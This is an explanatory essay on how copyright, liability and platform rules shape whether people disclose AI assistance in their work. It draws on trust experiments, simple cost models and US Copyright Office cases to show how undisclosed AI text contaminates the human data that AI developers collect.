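# How legal incentives shape honest disclosure of AI assistance and the supply of trustworthy human data

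## What disclosure of AI assistance is, and what human data is for

Disclosure of AI assistance is a statement, by the person responsible for a piece of work, that a generative AI system (software that produces text, images or sound on request) helped make it, and what the system contributed. Copyright law, liability rules and the terms of publishers and platforms all affect whether a person gains or loses by disclosing. Disclosure affects both readers and the companies that build AI systems. These companies collect enormous amounts of writing, ratings and test answers on the understanding that people produced them, and often have little evidence of this beyond people's word.

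Suppose a freelance writer gives a chatbot her notes for a magazine article, asks for a draft, rewrites the opening, corrects some facts and submits the piece under her own name. The magazine pays her and publishes it. An AI developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, later collects the article, and the developer uses it as human writing to train its next chatbot. Nobody has necessarily lied, since the editor never asked about AI, the writer never mentioned it, and the developer found no sign of it on the page.

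Everything she did with the chatbot is AI assistance, which means any use of such a system, from fixing grammar to producing the whole text. The passages whose wording the chatbot supplied are AI-generated material. She could have disclosed her use of the chatbot in a line under the article or in an email to the editor. Only the line would have left a disclosure record, which is a statement stored where a third party, such as the developer, can read it. Her silence counts as concealment if the magazine's rules required disclosure or a reader would reasonably have expected it. The disclosure penalty is what she stands to lose by disclosing (the fee, the next commission, some of her copyright).

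Writers have faced that penalty unevenly. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of cases in the trade publication Press Gazette. The best known is Alex Preston, whom the New York Times dropped as a freelance reviewer in March 2026 after he admitted using an AI tool on a draft. The tool had added material from a Guardian review, so the penalty was for plagiarism as well as AI use. A clearer example is Jo Tarnawsky, a contributor to the Australian news site Crikey, who confirmed that she had used ChatGPT to proofread, to suggest subheadings and in some cases to find better phrasings. Crikey took down that article and three earlier ones, though its editor conceded that nobody had sent her the guidelines beforehand. But the Wall Street Journal stood by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller, who said of his column "of course I used AI". Tobitt collects scandals, so the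 list doesn't show how many writers quietly disclose AI use and lose nothing.

The "reasonable expectation" part of the definition of concealment is hard to pin down because readers and writers expect different things. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people in the United States a short description of an AI-assisted text and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Some imagined themselves as the reader, others as the writer. Both groups were more likely to say yes when the AI's text was used largely unchanged. When the writer had let the AI lead, the imagined writers had about 80% lower odds of saying yes than the imagined readers. The study's coefficients imply that this gap nearly disappears when the writer steered the AI towards a definite plan. These answers are about hypothetical texts, not observed behaviour,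 but they suggest that readers most want disclosure, and writers feel least need to provide it, in cases like that of a freelancer who gives an AI her notes and uses what comes back.

### Where assistance becomes generation

AI assistance ranges from correcting a comma to writing a whole article, with no natural dividing line in between. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) describes a test set for detection software designed to cover this range. The source texts were news reports, introductions to academic papers and five-sentence stories, all written by people. Two language models reworked each text at three levels. At the lightest level, the model made minimal edits sentence by sentence. At the middle level, it had the full text and could restructure sentences and change the style. At the heaviest level, it received only a brief opening and wrote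 the rest.

Most people would call the lightest setting help and the heaviest generation. For everything between, the useful thing to ask is whose wording is on the page. A person can take ideas, a structure or corrections from a machine and still write every sentence. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, which govern books that authors publish themselves through Amazon, follow nearly this line. Authors must tell Amazon about text, images or translations that an AI tool created. They need not mention AI they used to edit, to check for errors or to brainstorm. (Amazon calls this exempt kind "AI-assisted", a narrower use of the phrase than the one above.)

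The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) draw the line differently. They are non-binding advice on the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on its output. The Commission exempts standard editing and changes that leave the substance and meaning of the input largely unchanged. Four ordinary cases show how far the tests agree.

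| What the writer did | Is the wording AI-generated? | Must she tell Amazon KDP? | Does the European Commission expect a mark on the AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a spelling check | No | No | No |
| Had AI translate her own article | Yes | Yes | No |
| Took an outline from AI and wrote the text by hand | No | No | On the outline, not on her article |
| Edited an AI draft by hand | Yes, wherever the AI's wording survives | Yes, even after substantial edits | On the draft, as the system delivers it |

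Copyright lawyers treat the outline the same way. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Generative AI Outputs*, brainstorming with AI does not by itself affect copyright in the finished work.

Translation is a difficult case, and the Commission seems to have found it so too. The law firm Covington's summary of the May 2026 draft guidelines listed AI translations among the changes that would need a mark, but the final text of July exempts them, along with spellchecking. The exemption may be sensible for labels meant to inform the public, since a translation conveys the author's meaning. But for someone collecting text to learn how Danes write Danish, an English article translated by a machine is AI-generated material whatever the EU requires, because the ideas are a person's but the Danish sentences were written by the machine.

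Amazon classifies an edited draft by who created the content first. A novelist who replaces nine sentences in ten of an AI draft must therefore declare it, while one who writes a full draft and has AI "refine" it throughout need not. The Commission would want a mark on that second text if the rewriting changed its style, structure and meaning. Asking who chose the words in each passage avoids both oddities. It also gives an answer in disputes that are otherwise hard to settle. Cath Ellis, an academic whose article the Sydney Morning Herald removed in June 2026, insisted, as Tobitt records, that the piece was "written with AI", not by it. Her university explained that she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material, which the system summarised as the basis for early drafts. She had a fair claim to the ideas, but any sentences that survived from those drafts were AI-generated.

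### What disclosure is not

A disclosure comes from the person responsible for the work. People easily mistake other signals for disclosure, such as the label a website or social network attaches to a post. That label may repeat what the uploader declared or rest on the platform's own guess. The European Commission explains that the AI Act does not require platforms to label content they merely pass on from others, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks they receive. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

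A watermark is a signal that an AI system builds into its output. It is one way to meet the Act's marking rule. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A watermark can contribute to provenance, meaning evidence of how and by whom a work was made, kept with the work or in a register. But the Commission's guidelines concern the artificial origin of content, not the identity of its creator, and AI providers need not keep a history of later changes. A watermark that survived in the freelancer's article would show that a chatbot had produced some of the text, but not that she rewrote the opening or whether she had told her editor.

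Disclosing AI assistance is also different from crediting the AI as an author. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) finds agreement among publishers and scientific societies that human authors must disclose relevant use of an AI tool but cannot list it as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Xexéo objects that most disclosures contain too little information. "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" may be true of a paper with three corrected commas and of one whose argument came from a chatbot. Guidance from the engineering society IEEE goes further and asks authors to identify the system, the sections affected and the level of use. That detail makes a large practical difference to anyone collecting text, who can then drop the affected sections and keep the rest.

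Lastly, AI developers publish statements about their training data. Xexéo distinguishes this kind of documentation, such as the "datasheets" that record how a dataset was assembled, from a statement about a particular text. The accuracy of the documentation depends on disclosure about the individual texts. A developer can in good faith describe a collection as human writing from the web and be wrong because the writers didn't disclose that they used AI.

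### What developers do with human data

Human data means text, images, ratings or answers whose value to the collector depends on a person having produced them. Much training data is not of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers deliberately train small models on the answers of larger ones. Those developers know that the data came from a model, but collectors of human data can be misled when AI output is submitted as a person's work.

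The freelancer's article went into pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a model. Developers gather an immense amount of text and other media, much of it from the internet, clean it, remove duplicates, and run the model through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the model errs, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge of language and the world. The model picks up the patterns in its training data, which in text written by people include odd phrasings, minority opinions and local knowledge. If an earlier chatbot wrote the text, the new model picks up that chatbot's patterns instead. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that repeating this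 many times can gradually remove the rarer features of the data, a process known as model collapse. One article makes no difference to a collection of that size, but the concern is that very many writers will make the same choice.

A base model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers tune it. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers or pick the better of two, and training rewards the model for producing the kind of answer they preferred. These ratings and comparisons, together with example answers that people write for the model to imitate, make up preference data. Most of this is paid work, according to Burden and colleagues, though companies with many users also collect thumbs up and thumbs down from them. For mathematics or code, a developer can often replace the human judge with an automatic check. No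 such check exists for whether a reply to a grieving person is kind, so a rating of that reply is useful only as evidence of what some person thought. If the freelancer takes on rating work in the evenings and, when tired, pastes each pair of answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer gets the chatbot's judgment instead of the human judgment it paid for.

Developers and researchers also need data from people to evaluate AI. Every claim that a model beats experts at a task depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on that task. Trials of AI tools also need a group of people who work without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which software developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster on average than those without. If some people in the second group had used an assistant without disclosing it,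 and it sped them up, the measured benefit would have been too small. If experts consult a chatbot during a baseline test, their score moves towards the chatbot's, and the test no longer compares AI with unaided people.

### Two meanings of contamination

The contamination that matters for disclosure is undisclosed AI output in data that its collector believes to be human. AI developers more often use "data contamination" to mean the leakage of test material into training data. Burden and colleagues note this usage in the digest of Harvard's law and technology journal and call the two problems unrelated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in the developers' sense, for models that have trained on questions that later appear in their evaluations.

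When test questions leak into a model's training data, the model's score comes out too high. Developers can address this themselves by searching the training data for the questions or writing new ones, without relying on anyone else to disclose anything. AI text in human data is harder to remove. Burden and colleagues judge the methods for detecting and removing it not very effective, so they expect developers to prize text from before 2022, when generative AI became widely available. For newer data, a great deal depends on whether the person who used AI says so. From here on, "contamination" refers only to AI text in human data.

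### Three regimes and two questions

Three bodies of rules shape that choice. Copyright law governs what the writer owns. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that AI output can be protected only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, so a writer who admits that AI generated some paragraphs may give up a claim to them. Liability rules govern who pays when an AI error does harm or when someone passes AI work off as human. These rules include labelling duties, which are legal obligations to mark AI content or to tell people that they are seeing it. Faegre Drinker notes that fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Platform rules, including those of publishers and of companies that hire people to rate AI answers, govern access, such as whether a book goes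 on sale or an editor commissions the writer again.

A disclosure regime can be judged by what a person loses by being honest and by whether honesty leaves a record that someone collecting data can read. A rule can do well on one count and badly on the other. When an author declares an AI-generated book to Amazon KDP, the guidelines contain no promise that Amazon will pass the answer on to readers or to anyone gathering text. The Financial Times, by contrast, made a public record in August 2026, when it learned that the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to condense a longer draft of his column. Its note, which Tobitt quotes, is at the top of the article, where any crawler can collect it. The newspaper wrote the note itself, after publication, to record that Hausmann had broken its rules.

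## When disclosing AI use pays

The freelancer who reworked a chatbot's draft can tell her editor or keep quiet, and either choice may cost her. If she tells, she pays the disclosure penalty, d, for certain. Silence costs nothing unless the AI use comes to light. If that happens with probability q and then costs her s, the expected cost of silence is q times s. Concealment pays as long as

q × s < d

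Suppose a freelancer's editor would cut her fee by $400 for an AI-assisted piece, and she would lose $3,000 in future commissions if the editor discovered that she had hidden it. Hiding then pays while q, the chance of discovery, is below 400/3,000, or about 13%. If one hidden draft in twenty is discovered, hiding costs her an expected $150, so disclosing leaves her $250 worse off. This comparison ignores conscience, which presumably keeps some people honest even when honesty costs them money. Heavy penalties still achieve little when discovery is unlikely. At a 1% chance of discovery, the loss s would have to exceed $40,000 before she gained by disclosing.

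In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model the same comparison on a platform such as YouTube. An AI-made video is worth v to its creator if viewers take it for human work. If it carries an AI label, it is worth fv, where f is a fraction that depends on how well the creator's audience tolerates AI. If the creator hides the AI use and the platform detects it, the value drops further, to fkv, and the platform adds a penalty p. In the terms above, d is v − fv, s is v − fkv + p, and q is the accuracy of the platform's detector.

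Suppose v is 1, a detector catches 60% of hidden AI use, and k is 0.8, where the last two values are ones Wu and colleagues use for illustration. With no penalty, disclosure beats concealment only for creators whose labelled work keeps at least 77% of its value. A penalty of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 19%.

Wu and colleagues also work out which penalty would be most profitable for the platform. When AI content is fairly weak, it is a penalty high enough to stop all concealment. When the content is better, it is a lower penalty that allows some concealment. Once AI content is good enough to drive out human work, the most profitable penalty is zero. This result is theoretical, but it gives data collectors reason to worry, because the platform loses its incentive to enforce honest labels just when AI output has become most common.

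### From private choices to contaminated data

A collector who wants human writing will usually discard whatever carries an AI label and keep the rest. Suppose 400 of 1,000 articles contain AI-generated material, and writers disclose it in 60% of those 400. The collector discards 240 articles and keeps 760, of which 160, or 21%, contain undisclosed AI text.

In general, let a be the share of works made with AI and h the share of their makers who disclose. The contamination of the pool not declared as AI is

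a(1 − h) / (1 − ah)

With a at 0.4, contamination is 37.5% when a tenth of AI users disclose, 21% when six in ten do, and 3% when 95% do. The 37.5% is hardly better than the 40% the collector would get by ignoring labels. Contamination also falls faster as disclosure rises. The first percentage point of disclosure lowers it by about 0.24 points, while a point gained near 95% lowers it by about 0.6. A rule that persuades only a few conscientious users to disclose therefore imposes d on them and gives the collector almost no benefit.

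For this purpose, h includes only disclosures the collector can read. If 60% of AI users tell their editors but only one in six of those editors prints a note, the effective h is 0.1, and contamination returns to 37.5%.

### Why silence stays ambiguous

According to a classic argument in economics, none of this concealment should last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it.

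Suppose five writers have articles that are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% AI-generated. An editor pays $1,000 for a fully human article and proportionally less as the AI share rises. If all five say nothing, the editor expects the average, 50%, and pays each of them $500. The writer who used no AI can get $1,000 by proving it. The other four articles now average 62.5% AI, so each writer would get only $375 by staying silent, and the writer at 25% can get $750 by proving that figure. The writers at 50% and 75% then disclose for the same reason. Only the writer whose article is fully AI-generated has nothing to gain from proof, so the editor can assume that any undisclosed article is fully AI-generated and pay nothing for it. Economists call this process unravelling, and it works without a disclosure law or penalty.

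Unravelling does require proof, and it has to start with the writer who used no AI, who can't prove it. Anyone can type "I used no AI". Once the fully generated article carries the same statement as the human one, the editor learns nothing from it, and all five writers get $500 again. An admission of AI use is much easier to believe, since few people would invent something that loses them money, but the writers who could truthfully make it would rather not. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a human creator whom the detector wrongly flags can always clear the charge on appeal, at no cost. In practice, a writer would have to keep drafts or a recording of the work, or rely on detection software that makes mistakes.

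For disclosure to pay, readers must also notice when a statement about AI use is missing and draw the right conclusion. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues) tested this in December 2024 with 1,500 adults in the United States. Everyone saw four real health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One group was told that AI had generated the messages, another that AI had edited them, and a third that AI had not been used. A fourth group saw no statement. A fifth also saw no statement, but learned afterwards that the CDC had used AI and had decided not to disclose it. If people read silence as an admission of AI use, they should have found the messages clearly more credible with the denial than with no statement. The difference was small and not statistically significant, and participants did not suspect AI when no one mentioned it.

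Other readers are more suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with research paper abstracts. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from. A disclosure settled their suspicions and made them trust the text more. For such readers, silence itself lowers trust, so d is small or even negative.

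The argument also assumes that buyers agree on what the worst case is. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 145 people who hire freelancers online. About 81% encouraged AI use in some form, and 39% wanted as much of it as possible. A freelancer might get no reward for proving to a client who wants as much AI use as possible that she used none.

### How much trust honesty costs

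The best-known measurements of the disclosure penalty come from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations that had or had not disclosed using AI for work such as routine emails, job application letters, tax refund estimates and graphic design. The researchers' own summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), reports more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors.

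In every experiment, participants trusted people who disclosed AI use less. Ober (2025) gives three of the effects in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. These are falls in trust ratings, so a 20% fall need not mean a 20% lower fee.

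In the grading experiment, some students learned that the professor had used AI, some learned that the professor had used a human teaching assistant, and some heard nothing about how the grading was done, according to Mirjam Glessmer's 2025 blog post on the paper. The first group trusted the professor least, so handing the grading to somebody else does not fully explain the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to reduced legitimacy, meaning a weaker sense that someone is doing a job properly. People expect certain work to involve human effort, and disclosing AI use draws attention to the absence of that effort.

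Several of the experiments tested ways to avoid the penalty. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. *I Use AI at Work*, an article by the same authors for the business school EGADE, adds that frequent AI users were no more forgiving than others.

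In these experiments, disclosing AI use lowered trust whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. This suggests that a legal duty would not turn an AI statement into a neutral formality, like a list of ingredients. A disclosure law can still work, but mainly by making exposure more likely or more damaging for those who hide their AI use.

Exposure by a third party did more damage (s) than disclosure (d). That result alone doesn't support the suggestion in Schilke and Reimann's summary that being upfront may be the better policy. If exposure is certain, s only has to be larger than d for disclosure to be the better choice, but if exposure is unlikely, s has to be many times larger.

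A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann (2026), *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director fired a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. They gave him an average trust score of 2.38, against 2.81 from the other half. The gap is 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which psychologists usually consider moderate. A supplementary experiment with the same design found a similar pattern, but the same two researchers ran it. Drafting a dismissal letter is also one of the least sympathetic uses of AI. Elsewhere in the paper, 54 of 130 people had no concerns about a manager who disclosed that she screened job applicants with ChatGPT.

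Experiments on written work have mostly found smaller penalties. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early version of their research, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found that disclosure had no meaningful effect on how people rated creative or descriptive writing. The same team then ran 16 experiments on stories and poems with 27,491 participants. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports that these did show a penalty, even when readers believed that a person had written the piece with AI's help. The penalty averaged 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and no reframing reliably reduced it. The data end in June 2024, so they can't show how readers react now that AI writing is far more familiar.

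Long and colleagues also found small losses. Upfront disclosure lowered ratings of the health messages' credibility and the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points each on seven-point scales. Whether the note said "edited" or "generated" made no clear difference, which is discouraging for people who used AI only lightly. People who saw a disclosure also learned less from the messages. The study's coefficient implies 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly, a drop of about three percentage points from the average score. Long and colleagues instead describe it as 17% less information retained.

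The group that learned of the hidden AI use afterwards rated the CDC's trustworthiness a further 0.50 points lower than the group that had known from the start. Exposure therefore lowered trust by about 0.68 points in all, and disclosure by 0.18. By the inequality, hiding AI use preserves more trust on average when the chance of exposure is below about 26%. That is only a rough guide, since the CDC is a well-known institution and a freelancer may have just one client to lose. But it suggests that even a small disclosure penalty can outweigh a much larger penalty for exposure if exposure is unlikely.

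How much a disclosure lowers readers' ratings also depends on the kind of AI use disclosed. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), quality ratings for essays and stories fell most when readers learned that AI had generated new content. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar pattern with abstracts. Readers rated those labelled as human-written and AI-edited highest for clarity, and those labelled as fully AI-written lowest for quality and trust.

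*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news stories with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust, but with 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosure. If the result holds up, it is a problem for data collectors, who need detailed disclosures.

People also avoid the penalty by using less AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 workers through the freelance site Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator would recommend some of the workers for better-paid work. When workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, they switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator would also see how often they switched, the figure fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

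The workers had reason to be cautious. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, with pay that depended only on their partner's future accuracy. On average, they marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. The task was ordinary data annotation, the kind of work that supplies AI developers with labels, and the workers gave up some accuracy to look independent.

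### How many people keep quiet

Freelancers provide the clearest picture of disclosure at work. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and found that about 79% used AI in their jobs. The most common approach was to admit AI use only when a client asked, and an answer given only to the client leaves no disclosure record.

Nearly two-thirds of these freelancers believed that clients could spot AI use most of the time just by looking at the work, so their silence did not come from expecting to get away with it. Clients were much less sure, and rated their own ability to recognise AI use at 3.11 out of 5. One freelancer took a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". In the inequality, such workers overestimate q but think s is close to zero, because they assume the client already knows and doesn't mind. But clients generally preferred workers to raise the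 matter themselves.

Explicit policies did not fix the misunderstanding. Freelancers volunteered more about their AI use under policies that encouraged it, whereas clients most wanted disclosure under policies that discouraged or banned AI use. This is what we would expect if freelancers weigh the consequences of disclosure, because a ban gives them more to lose by answering honestly.

The evidence on ordinary employees is weaker. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, writes that about 70% of knowledge workers regularly use generative AI without consistently disclosing it, but she names no survey. Schilke and Reimann mention, without giving numbers, surveys in which most people favour disclosure and many hesitate to disclose their own use. Any such survey may undercount undisclosed use, because a person who hides AI use from an employer may also hide it from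 a researcher.

To get around underreporting, researchers can ask people about others' AI use as well as their own. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 university students this way in *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The researchers conclude that embarrassment is a main reason for the gap. The Hechinger Report describes a second survey, of 98 undergraduates, in which some equated admitting AI use with admitting laziness or an inability to do the coursework alone. It also gives the rival explanation that students see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops and overestimate how common it is, much as they overestimate how heavily their classmates drink.

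The contamination formula gives very different results depending on which explanation is right. If 90% of students use AI and 60% admit it, three-quarters of those who say they don't use it actually do, but if 60% is the true rate, none of them do.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found almost no gap at a liberal arts college, where students estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork and 62.0% reported using it at least occasionally. The same calculation would put hidden users at about 7% of those who deny using AI, though this figure is very approximate because the two questions were worded differently. Still, two broadly similar surveys yield estimates of 7% and 75%, and neither measured students' actual use.

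*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) did observe behaviour, and found that people also mispredict their own AI use. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did when given the task. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. Participants were predicting their use, not reporting it afterwards, but someone who uses a chatbot this casually may well forget it when filling in a disclosure form. Others think they have nothing to report. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, in which possible reasons for not disclosing included that researchers judged their own use appropriate and felt that AI had become normal. Higher fines would do little about this kind of nondisclosure, but a form with specific questions might help.

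Still, much nondisclosure is deliberate. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some closed browser tabs or dimmed their screens when others came near. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who openly used AI themselves.

### Ticking the box to be safe

Penalties for silence can also produce too much disclosure. A writer who used no AI may still be accused of using it, and can avoid the accusation by declaring AI use. A publisher that doesn't know whether its freelancers used AI can print "AI tools may have contributed to this article" on every page.

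Suppose a magazine bans for life anyone whose undeclared AI use is discovered, but treats articles with a ticked AI box exactly like the rest. Ticking the box has no downside and removes a serious risk, so all 1,000 contributors tick it, including the 600 who wrote every word themselves. Every AI user has disclosed, so h is 100%. But a ticked article has a 40% chance of containing AI text, the same as if there were no box, and a collector looking for human writing finds no unticked articles.

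Milder versions do damage as well. Let g be the share of people who used no AI but tick the box regardless. The contamination of the unlabelled pool becomes

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)(1 − g)]

When 40% of writers use AI (a = 0.4) and 95% of them disclose it (h = 95%), contamination is 3% if no one else ticks the box. If half of the writers who didn't use AI also tick it, contamination doubles to about 6%, and the pool shrinks from 62% of all articles to 32%. If 95% of them tick it, contamination is 40% again, because users and non-users now tick at the same rate. A high disclosure rate therefore doesn't prove that a rule works.

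One remedy is to require the kind of detail that IEEE asks of its authors, because a false declaration then takes some effort to invent. Honest users have to make an effort too, and if detailed statements do lower readers' trust, they also lose some of that trust.

A modest disclosure penalty is useful here, because it stops people who used no AI from ticking the box. Let e be the probability that such a person faces a false accusation that sticks, at the same cost s. They will leave the box empty as long as d is more than e times s, while AI users will tick it as long as d is less than q times s. Both groups answer truthfully only if

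e × s < d < q × s

With s at $3,000, a 20% chance of catching hidden AI use and a 2% chance of a false accusation, any penalty d between $60 and $600, including the freelancer's $400, leads both groups to answer truthfully. The range narrows as false accusations become more common. If the innocent are as likely to be accused as the guilty, no value of d works for both groups.

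## Copyright's demand for a human author and the duty to disclose AI material

In the United States, part of the penalty for disclosing AI use is the loss of a legal right. An author who tells the Copyright Office that AI wrote three chapters of her book gives up any copyright claim to those chapters, but if she keeps quiet, the Office will probably register the whole book.

An author who doesn't disclose that AI wrote some of her chapters gets a copyright certificate that seems to cover them, but she has no copyright in those chapters, because US law protects only what a person expressed. The certificate may still be useful to her, since a publisher that wants to reprint a chapter will usually find it easier to pay than to investigate who wrote it.

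### What a person can own

The US Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "authors". In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer was an author because his picture expressed his own conception, rejecting the defendant's argument that the camera had merely reproduced what stood in front of it. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) relied on this case in its guidance on works that contain AI-generated material. For each work, the Office asks whether a person or a machine conceived and executed the expression.

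The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) explains that someone who only writes prompts does not meet the human authorship requirement. Copyright covers the expression of an idea but not the idea, and the Office treats a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea. To illustrate this, its staff asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. They specified the fog, the lighting and the composition, but not the cat's breed, pose or expression, which Gemini filled in. The image also lacked the detailed wood they had requested and included an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

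The Office also drew on cases about commissioned work, in which a client who gives an artist detailed directions does not become the author unless the artist's part is mechanical, like taking dictation. Revising a prompt hundreds of times does not make the user an author, because copyright does not reward effort alone and the Office regards each attempt as another roll of the dice. Picking the best result is not authorship either.

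The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagree. They told the Office that a person should count as the author if their detailed instructions shape the output to an original conception. The Office accepted that future systems might give users enough control to count as authors. Its conclusion depends on how systems behaved in January 2025, so it could become outdated even if the law doesn't change.

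People who use AI can still own the copyright in what they contribute themselves. If they feed their own work into a system, they keep the copyright in whatever remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face with roses and had an AI system turn the drawing into a photorealistic image, *Rose Enigma*. The Copyright Office registered the image, but only for the parts of the drawing that viewers can still make out. People can also own their creative changes to AI output and their creative selection and arrangement of it.

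Protection for an arrangement can be thin. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) describes the case of Elisa Shupe, who wrote a novel with ChatGPT. Her lawyers argued that she had adjusted almost every line, but the registration she won in April 2024 covers only the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". She can sue someone who copies the book as it stands, but probably not someone who reorders the text.

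The freelancer who had a chatbot draft her article would own the copyright in the opening she rewrote and in any phrases from her notes that survived in the draft. Her factual corrections would add little to what she owns, because copyright doesn't protect facts. A rival website could copy the chatbot's remaining paragraphs word for word, and neither she nor the magazine could use copyright to stop it.

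### When an author has to disclose

Copyright arises as soon as someone writes an original work down. Registration is optional, but US owners need it (or a formal refusal) before they can sue for infringement. Only people who apply to register must disclose AI material. The freelancer could sell unregistered articles for years without copyright law requiring her to disclose any use of AI.

An applicant must disclose AI-generated material that is more than minimal and exclude it from her claim, which lawyers call disclaiming it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the material is more than minimal if it would have been creative enough for its own copyright had a person produced it.

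In one of their invented examples, a children's author who writes in rhyming couplets gets stuck six or seven times and has AI supply a couplet each time. He has to disclose this. A publisher doesn't have to disclose using AI to check spelling and build a table of contents, and neither does a novelist who asks AI for plot points and sample dialogue but writes every sentence herself. The test is close to asking whose wording is on the page, except that fragments too short or too plain for copyright don't count. An audience member asked for an exact threshold, but the Office has no rule based on the number of words or pixels.

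### Four applicants

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and openly named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much human direction would be enough. It also declined to consider his argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had waived that argument at the Office.

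Kashtanova was less open about an earlier work, the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. The September 2022 application did not mention that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures, and the Office registered the whole book. Kashtanova then announced on social media that the Office had registered AI artwork. The Office asked questions, cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one for the text and the arrangement of text and images. The new registration kept the original effective date, so Kashtanova ended up with about what an honest application would have secured.

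That month, Jason Allen also applied to register the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* without mentioning AI. The examiner already knew the picture because it had won the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition and attracted national attention as an AI image. Allen had used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney and then edited the result in Photoshop. When the Office asked him to disclaim what Midjourney had produced, he declined, and the Office refused registration. He sued in September 2024.

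According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), Allen accuses the Copyright Office of a double standard, since photographers hold copyright in their pictures even when much of what the camera records is due to chance. The government replies that he gave Midjourney ideas and Midjourney determined how they were expressed. It adds that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the rest of the image.

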